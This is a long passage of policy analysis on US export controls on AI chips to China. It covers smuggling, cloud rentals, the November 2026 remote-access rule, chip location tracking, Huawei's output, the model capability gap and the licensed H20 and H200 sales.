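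Amodei, who argued for compute denial, thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The Supermicro case implies a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate is worth about $12 billion and the low end of its range about $5 billion, so Amodei probably underestimated how much smugglers could hide. But his main aim was to keep China from getting millions of chips, and even the top of Epoch AI's range is below two million.

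Smuggling also raises the price buyers pay, so the controls work partly like a heavy tax. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which means a Chinese developer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many chips. But tighter controls can make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20. Nvidia's later halt of licensed sales may have the same effect.

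### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). The allegations involve billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Most of that value comes from the case against several Supermicro employees. Prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Of these, the indictment specifically identifies $510 million worth as having gone to China, all from April and May 2025. The evidence is stronger in smaller cases. A plea agreement in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 chips believed to have arrived. Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers.

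Catching a smuggler is easier than stopping a shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier sales. By then the chips are already in use, and prosecution seldom recovers them, though it can deter other smugglers and help researchers measure the trade.

Megaspeed has caused the most political trouble. The Singapore company, founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Smuggling, storage elsewhere or lawful resale could explain the gap of about 50,000, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

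Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the missing chips. Every controlled chip in its Malaysian data centres needed a licence if its ultimate parent was Chinese, but none did if the company was really Singaporean. C4ADS describes a web of owners who "may have ties" to China, which is well short of showing that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed. BIS's headquarters test is easy to write into a rule, but applying it can take months of work on company records in several countries.

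According to the Department of Justice, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

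Senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for records by 1 December. They wanted to know whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In their statement, the departments allege no wrongdoing by Nvidia or officials.

BIS can put a company on the Entity List with much less evidence than a conviction requires, so it can act faster than prosecutors. It may have good reason to pause its inquiry while they build a criminal case, since two sets of investigators can get in each other's way. But pausing gives up that speed, and an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years.

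### Renting instead of buying

The controls covered only shipments, so a Chinese company could rent chips from an Indonesian data centre, which needed no licence to buy them unless it had a Chinese parent. BIS could have restricted rentals through conditions on the licences it did issue, but it had not done so (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States, because a sale from Nvidia to an American data centre is not an export.

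Several large rentals by Chinese companies are publicly known. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called renting abroad "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

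The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is much harder to establish than the amount smuggled. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent. That is an upper limit on Chinese use and gives little indication of the actual amount. Still, Chinese companies would need to rent only about 7 percent of those chips to match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, which excludes rented chips. BIS gave no figure when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

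The case for allowing rentals is serious, since a cloud company can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a smuggled server. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese developers from how they use American cloud services, and that Washington can threaten to end access in a crisis, though it can carry out the threat only once. Ending access early might also speed up China's work on its own chips or provoke retaliation, as when China answered an expansion of American controls in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

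Cutting off access to rented chips doesn't take back the models a customer has already trained on them. If ByteDance rents chips for six months and downloads the weights, ending the contract afterwards only stops it from training the next model there. Renting gives Washington more control when the customer needs the chips every day to run its models. If the controls are meant to limit Chinese training, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor.

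### The restrictions of November 2026

BIS responded with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. At 15,824 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

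Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan come to 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's Indonesian rental comes to nearly seven times if its chips are also B200s.

At peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule's limit is well below what frontier training requires. That many chips can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, to train the model on which it built R1. The same job would take about five months on 760 such chips.

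An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a single system among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A data centre that bought its chips to serve Malaysian customers also needs a licence if it later supplies Chinese ones above the threshold. But the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, and BIS set no limit on the total one Chinese company may rent from unrelated suppliers. Chips scattered in this way are poorly suited to training one large model, though they can run finished ones.

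Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. The rule therefore lets officials end most large rentals to Chinese companies, but whether they do depends on licensing decisions they have yet to make.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption covers an important part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's ordinary business, but it also brings back the problem of separating harmless from dangerous uses of the same chip. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers tested it on cooperative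 systems and have not systematically tried it on customers who want to disguise their work. Recommender systems also need training, which makes the distinction harder to draw.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil targets diversion. It lets officials examine a buyer like Megaspeed and, if necessary, refuse a licence before the chips arrive.

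This part of the rule also has a large exclusion for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Chips going to them need no licence under it, as long as BIS receives the required reports. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there would have to apply for one.

This exclusion serves both compute denial and stack export. An American owner has to answer American subpoenas and has a large business at home to lose, so BIS can trust it with chips more readily than a two-year-old company with unclear owners. The exclusion also gives Malaysian customers who want the best chips quickly a reason to rent them from an American cloud company. The Diffusion Rule favoured American companies for the same reasons, but it let each of them place no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one middle-group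 country. The new exclusion has no such limit.

American ownership guards better against smuggling than against renting, since cloud companies make their money by renting out their chips. The exclusion does not cover the remote-access requirement, so Microsoft's Johor data centre would still need a licence to receive chips for Chinese customers above the threshold.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. In a letter of 12 November, senators had asked Commerce to address American subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well as smuggling and remote access, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese customers lose access to rented chips in Malaysia, some may try to rent in Virginia instead, though they would have more reason to worry about American surveillance there.

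President Trump then confused matters at a White House briefing on 20 November by saying that the administration was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them. He promised "tremendous penalties" and added that he had not briefed his officials. The rule contains no such ban, and within days Commerce agreed to license up to 300,000 chips for Qatar.

### Who does the checking

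The CNAS report puts BIS's total 2025 budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House requested $313 million for 2026, a 64 percent increase, and CNAS urged Congress to grant it, partly because fines could cover the cost. The Department of Justice says Commerce's penalties across all export cases are eighteen times what they were under President Biden. That is evidence of tougher punishment, but a few very large fines can produce such a rise without many more smugglers being caught.

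BIS's workload is also growing. Tan notes that GAO had already found the bureau struggling to enforce controls on physical goods. The bureau's staff must now review licences for five more countries, judge which data centres are linked, and, to avoid interruptions for existing suppliers to Chinese companies, decide those suppliers' applications within 90 days. More money would help, but the bureau also needs people who can read a Malaysian company's accounts or recognise a half-empty data centre.

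Washington relies on other governments for much of the checking. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). In the November rule, BIS backs such requests with threats, saying it may respond to a country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Those threats are credible, but Washington is asking other countries to enforce an American policy, and those that want to attract data centres gain jobs and investment from the trade they are supposed to police.

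Cloud companies have to check too, since they are the ones who know their customers. An exporter breaks the remote-access rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Industry objects that this makes private firms investigate the owners of their customers' owners. Tan warns that the expense could lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips instead. Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to spare for export, so this threat is stronger for the end of the decade than for 2027. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important issues, and says that BIS made "contestable" assertions about whether some past rentals were legal.

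### Chips that can prove where they are

A location check would let BIS find missing chips without visiting every data centre. CNAS proposes software that lets an owner show that a chip is not in China. BIS could require such proof as a condition of an export licence.

The simplest way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. No part of mainland China is that close to Singapore. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which identifies it. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may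 only reflect a slow network.

A smuggled chip may never respond to a location check. The check is still useful, because BIS would know which chip had not responded and who had bought it, and could ask that buyer to produce it. An inspector who arrives at a warehouse with a list of 200 unresponsive chips has a much easier job than one who has to count 50,000. Location checks would do nothing about remote access, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

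Measuring what a chip does is much further off. Ansari reports estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. By then smugglers and customers will have gone through several generations of hardware.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of check compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give Commerce a year after enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been diverted. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a signal from the chip or a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises.

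Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly notes that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and an owner with enough warning can prepare for them. The bill also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". An administration could use it to impose strict location checks, or could settle for occasional audits if it wanted to spare Nvidia the trouble.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and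 did not respond to requests for comment, so the story rests on Foster's word. Still, the timing method needs no scientific advance, so it is fairer to object that tracking is untested at scale than that it is infeasible.

Another objection is that a foreign bank or ministry may not trust equipment that reports to an American company, and a Chinese competitor would certainly mention this in a sales pitch. Designers can limit the problem by having the chip send only a signed reply and giving the software no power to shut the chip down. But if Washington then found a chip in the wrong place, it could only block further sales to the buyer.

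In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has yet to publish the final text or vote on it.

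The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the November rule by expanding the legal definition of an export to include use over a network. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, including rentals from data centres inside the United States. The House passed one version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and had passed a revised version by May 2026. The bill would not ban anything directly, so BIS would still have to write the regulations, decide which Chinese customers and uses to restrict, and find the staff to enforce the rules.

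## Has denial slowed China's AI or sped up its chip industry?

Export controls could stop all smuggling and still fail if they helped Huawei replace Nvidia. Supporters of denial predict that China will stay short of computing power and that this will hold back its AI. Critics predict that the controls will give Huawei a protected home market, and that Huawei will use the revenue and customers to catch up.

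Both predictions could be right, since denial might leave China with too few chips in 2026 but a stronger chip industry in 2035 than it would otherwise have built. Huawei's rising sales don't show which prediction is right, because everyone expects Huawei to sell more when Nvidia sells less. Better evidence would be whether Huawei is gaining on Nvidia, and whether its sales are limited by demand or by how many chips it can make. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it gains little from Nvidia's absence.

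The controls' effect on China's AI and chip industries is hard to measure because nobody can observe a China that kept buying Nvidia's best chips after 2022. Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't solve the problem, since OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after BIS published the first rule. Even without the controls, demand for AI chips would have soared and Beijing would have cared more about making them.

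### How much computing power China has

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its working buildings have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

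Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, began with satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment roughly indicates how many chips it can run. Four buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in total. Others had so little that they probably do not hold AI chips. Signs such as moving fans suggested that three of the four were in use. The researchers then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs.

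Their 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even its upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Two sites are a poor guide to two countries, though. Horinger is probably not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another data centre in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, at 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects 388,000 by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 for Horinger by early 2028. Chinese companies also use many chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives an estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, about 12 times Horinger's current capacity. The same estimate projects that rented capacity will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it dates from October, before BIS restricted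 remote access.

The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller than the gap between the two sites, but still very large. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It used customs records, which are informative because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so a chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

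Some of this gap would exist without the controls, because American cloud companies spend much more on data centres than Chinese ones do. But the controls clearly limit China's supply of chips. Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, which they would have no reason to do if they could get enough chips legally.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates in a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans that the company made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. On its own, that growth fits the prediction that a protected market would speed up China's chip industry. But Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much more powerful chips in 2026. Huawei's output that year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty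 range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is still only 6 percent.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that Huawei would produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The gap is still large, at about 25 to one.

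Huawei designs its own chips, but it increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses an older kind and prints its finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

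For a time Huawei got around this by having another company order silicon from TSMC on its behalf. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the total at 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC. Its two main dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI rates the 950 at 0.5 of an H100 and the older 910C at 0.76, although the 910C could not do the 8-bit arithmetic that the 950 can.

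High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The researchers worked out Huawei's likely output from the memory it could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
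| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips therefore contain foreign memory that the company can no longer buy legally. The figures for smuggled memory are speculative, as Epoch AI admits, because they rest on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

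Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would reach about 11 percent. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to nearly match the speed of Nvidia's B200, a 2024 chip, in late 2028. These forecasts could be too pessimistic about Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company presented a faster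 schedule in September 2026, but they still think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Comparing raw speed also understates how well Huawei's chips perform for some work. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs. Huawei also plans to connect 8,192 chips in a single network, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack. However, chips at opposite ends of Huawei's network cannot exchange data as quickly as neighbouring chips can.

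The evidence so far suggests that supply limits Huawei's AI chip sales more than demand does. The company has put off selling these chips around the world because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The Institute for Progress argues from this kind of shortage that American sales would do little to slow Chinese self-sufficiency, since Huawei could sell its whole output with or without American competition.

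That argument is strong for 2026 and weaker for later years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an analysts' forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall to about 8 percent, from 66 percent in 2024. Huawei can invest some of the resulting revenue in future chips. It also gains users who find the faults in CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Chinese developers had little reason to put up with CANN while they could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Epoch AI thinks their work on CANN could start a cycle of improvement like CUDA's, but that this cycle has barely begun.

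### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than chip figures suggest. Parekh (2026), in a 29 November commentary in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months, lengthening to nine as the United States restricts access to chips and models. Government tests are firmer evidence than one commentator's judgement, though they cover a narrower set of abilities. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the best closed ones in cyber tasks during 2026. The open models it tested included China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

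In July 2026 that institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their joint report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

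The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards turned off, so ordinary users would get less help with an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The tests did not measure how well the model writes software or does mathematics. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the gap in cyber ability is "real but narrowing".

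The results are mixed for supporters of denial. The American lead was widest on the hardest tasks, which matter most in a contest between states. But Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a weakly secured network by itself, at least when nobody was defending it, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

The gap is small partly because a follower can learn from the leader. Chinese developers can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. This is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for attack code, so a developer copying their models would collect few examples of it.

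The other reason is that training a model is a single large job, while running it takes chips for as long as people use it. At peak speed, Horinger's chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A country with a few sites of that size can train a very good model if it gives training priority.

Suppose one country has 100 units of computing power, another has 10, and training the best model takes five. After each trains that model, the first has 95 units left to run it and the second has five. The first can therefore run 19 times as many copies, although it started with only ten times as much computing power. In reality, the second country's model would also be somewhat worse, because developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run.

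A good model can take a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 H100s, and answering questions takes additional memory. One running copy can serve many people at once, but a company with millions of users needs many copies.

Publishing a model's weights lets customers supply the chips themselves. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China has concentrated on spreading cheap open-weight models partly because export controls left it short of computing power. If so, denial has encouraged the spread of Chinese models, the outcome supporters of stack export most want to avoid. Publishing weights brings in less money than selling access. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, though low prices account for part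 of the difference.

Chinese chips have also started to run popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Huawei designed the 950 for this kind of work, which has two stages. The model first processes the whole question, which takes mostly raw calculation. It then generates the answer piece by piece, fetching its weights from memory for each piece. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is for the first stage, and the 950DT is for the second. This split lets Huawei save its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the stage that needs it.

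Training on Chinese chips has been harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not get a run to finish. The delivery company Meituan has since trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* says this proves that such training is possible but does not prove parity, because one cannot tell from a finished model how much time and money the training wasted.

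The small gap between models is therefore weak evidence that denial does not work. Chinese developers built their best models with help from smuggled chips, rented chips and American models' answers, and the United States began to restrict the rentals only in November 2026. If computing power matters as much as Amodei thinks, the American lead should grow during 2027. If the gap stays the same even though the new rule cuts off most rentals, his argument will look much weaker.

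### Did the controls cause China's drive for its own chips?

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan, then worth more than $20 billion, and added a larger one in 2019. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials within ten years. Hugging Face also says China began working on its own chips years before the AI boom. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018.

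The AI chip controls therefore did not create the policy, but American pressure may still have had an effect, because it also began before 2022. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, which gave the company an urgent reason to find manufacturers at home. In 2024, after the AI chip controls, China set up a third fund about as large as the first two together.

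The controls probably did more to change the behaviour of Chinese customers. Before 2022, Beijing could pay for factories, but companies such as Alibaba and Tencent still preferred Nvidia's chips. When they could no longer count on getting them, they had a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips, as the government wanted. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has also told technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations abroad, and that it approves imports case by case, even for chips that Washington has licensed (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

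The result still falls short of what Beijing wants. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for Chinese hardware and software to go from "usable" to "easy to use", according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). On the evidence so far, the controls have sped up China's adoption of its own chips, while restrictions on machines and memory have limited the number and quality of the chips it can make. The second effect is larger at present, and whether it stays larger depends mostly on Chinese factories.

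### Machines instead of chips

Many analysts think controls on chipmaking machines matter more than controls on chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats the machines as China's first bottleneck and weak software as its second. The Institute for Progress also blames Huawei's low output on American and allied controls on equipment.

A chipmaking machine adds more to China's chip supply than a smuggled chip does, because it can produce chips for as long as the factory can keep it running. Machines are also easier to track. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, each about the size of a bus, and they need the company's engineers and spare parts to stay in use.

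Controls on equipment also weaken the main objection to controls on chips. Denying China Nvidia's chips leaves more customers for Huawei, but Huawei cannot serve them if SMIC cannot expand. Most of the limit on SMIC's technology comes from the equipment controls rather than the chip controls. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, three years before BIS restricted sales of AI chips.

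Equipment controls cannot completely replace chip controls, because a country that can buy enough chips does not need to make them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Equipment controls also work slowly, because factories keep the machines they already have, and the controls have let many more through. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools and still buy chemicals and materials that only foreign companies make.

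The objection about protected markets also applies to chipmaking machines, because Chinese toolmakers gain customers if Chinese factories cannot buy foreign tools. Toolmakers may take longer to catch up than chip designers, since the most advanced machines depend on thousands of specialised parts. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei plans to make up for its older chipmaking machines by stacking two layers of logic, so that a chip has as many transistors per square millimetre as a much more advanced one. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and expects to use the method in its Ascend line in 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips in 2028, with denser layers. But the export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond the layers together, and Chinese factories are buying them. China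 accounted for about 27 percent of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of such machines, in the first half of 2025, and 45 percent in the last quarter.

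## What happened when the United States sold AI chips to China

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the United States twice followed Lutnick and Sacks's recommendation to sell China a chip good enough to keep its developers on American technology. It tried first with the H20, the weak chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then with the much stronger H200. If the theory was right, Chinese companies would buy in large numbers and keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei would lose customers.

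### The H20 for 15 percent

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when US officials told the company it needed one because Chinese buyers might put the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

In July the administration reversed itself, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had first asked for 20 percent.

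The legal basis for this payment was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The payment also did nothing for security, because a chip that would help the Chinese military helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid.

There was little revenue to share. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors", and cited American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia said there were none. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior leaders. In the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1 percent of what it had sold in the ten weeks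 before the April order. The government's 15 percent share of the $50 million would be $7.5 million.

The H20 was not a very good test, because Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, was already much better at raw calculation:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | US government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | 15 percent of revenue |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | None |
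| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 25 percent tariff |

The H20 had a fifth of the 910C's TPP but 25 percent faster memory, so its advantage was in running models. The H200 beats the 910C on both measures, by about 30 percent in TPP and 50 percent in memory speed, so Chinese developers had good technical reasons to want it for training models as well as for running them.

### The H200 for 25 percent

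In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that 25 percent "will be paid to the United States of America", according to his post as quoted by ArcaMax. Under the new arrangement, the chips had to go from Taiwan to the United States before continuing to China, so that the government could charge a 25 percent import tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form.

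BIS set the other terms in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X barely meets the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 far exceeds it.

Applicants had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that each product also had to be independently tested in the United States to verify its performance and security. Capping shipments to China at half of a product's American sales made sense as a limit on China's computing power, but it worked against the goal of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, because a company that may not get all the chips it needs from Nvidia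 has to keep a second supplier.

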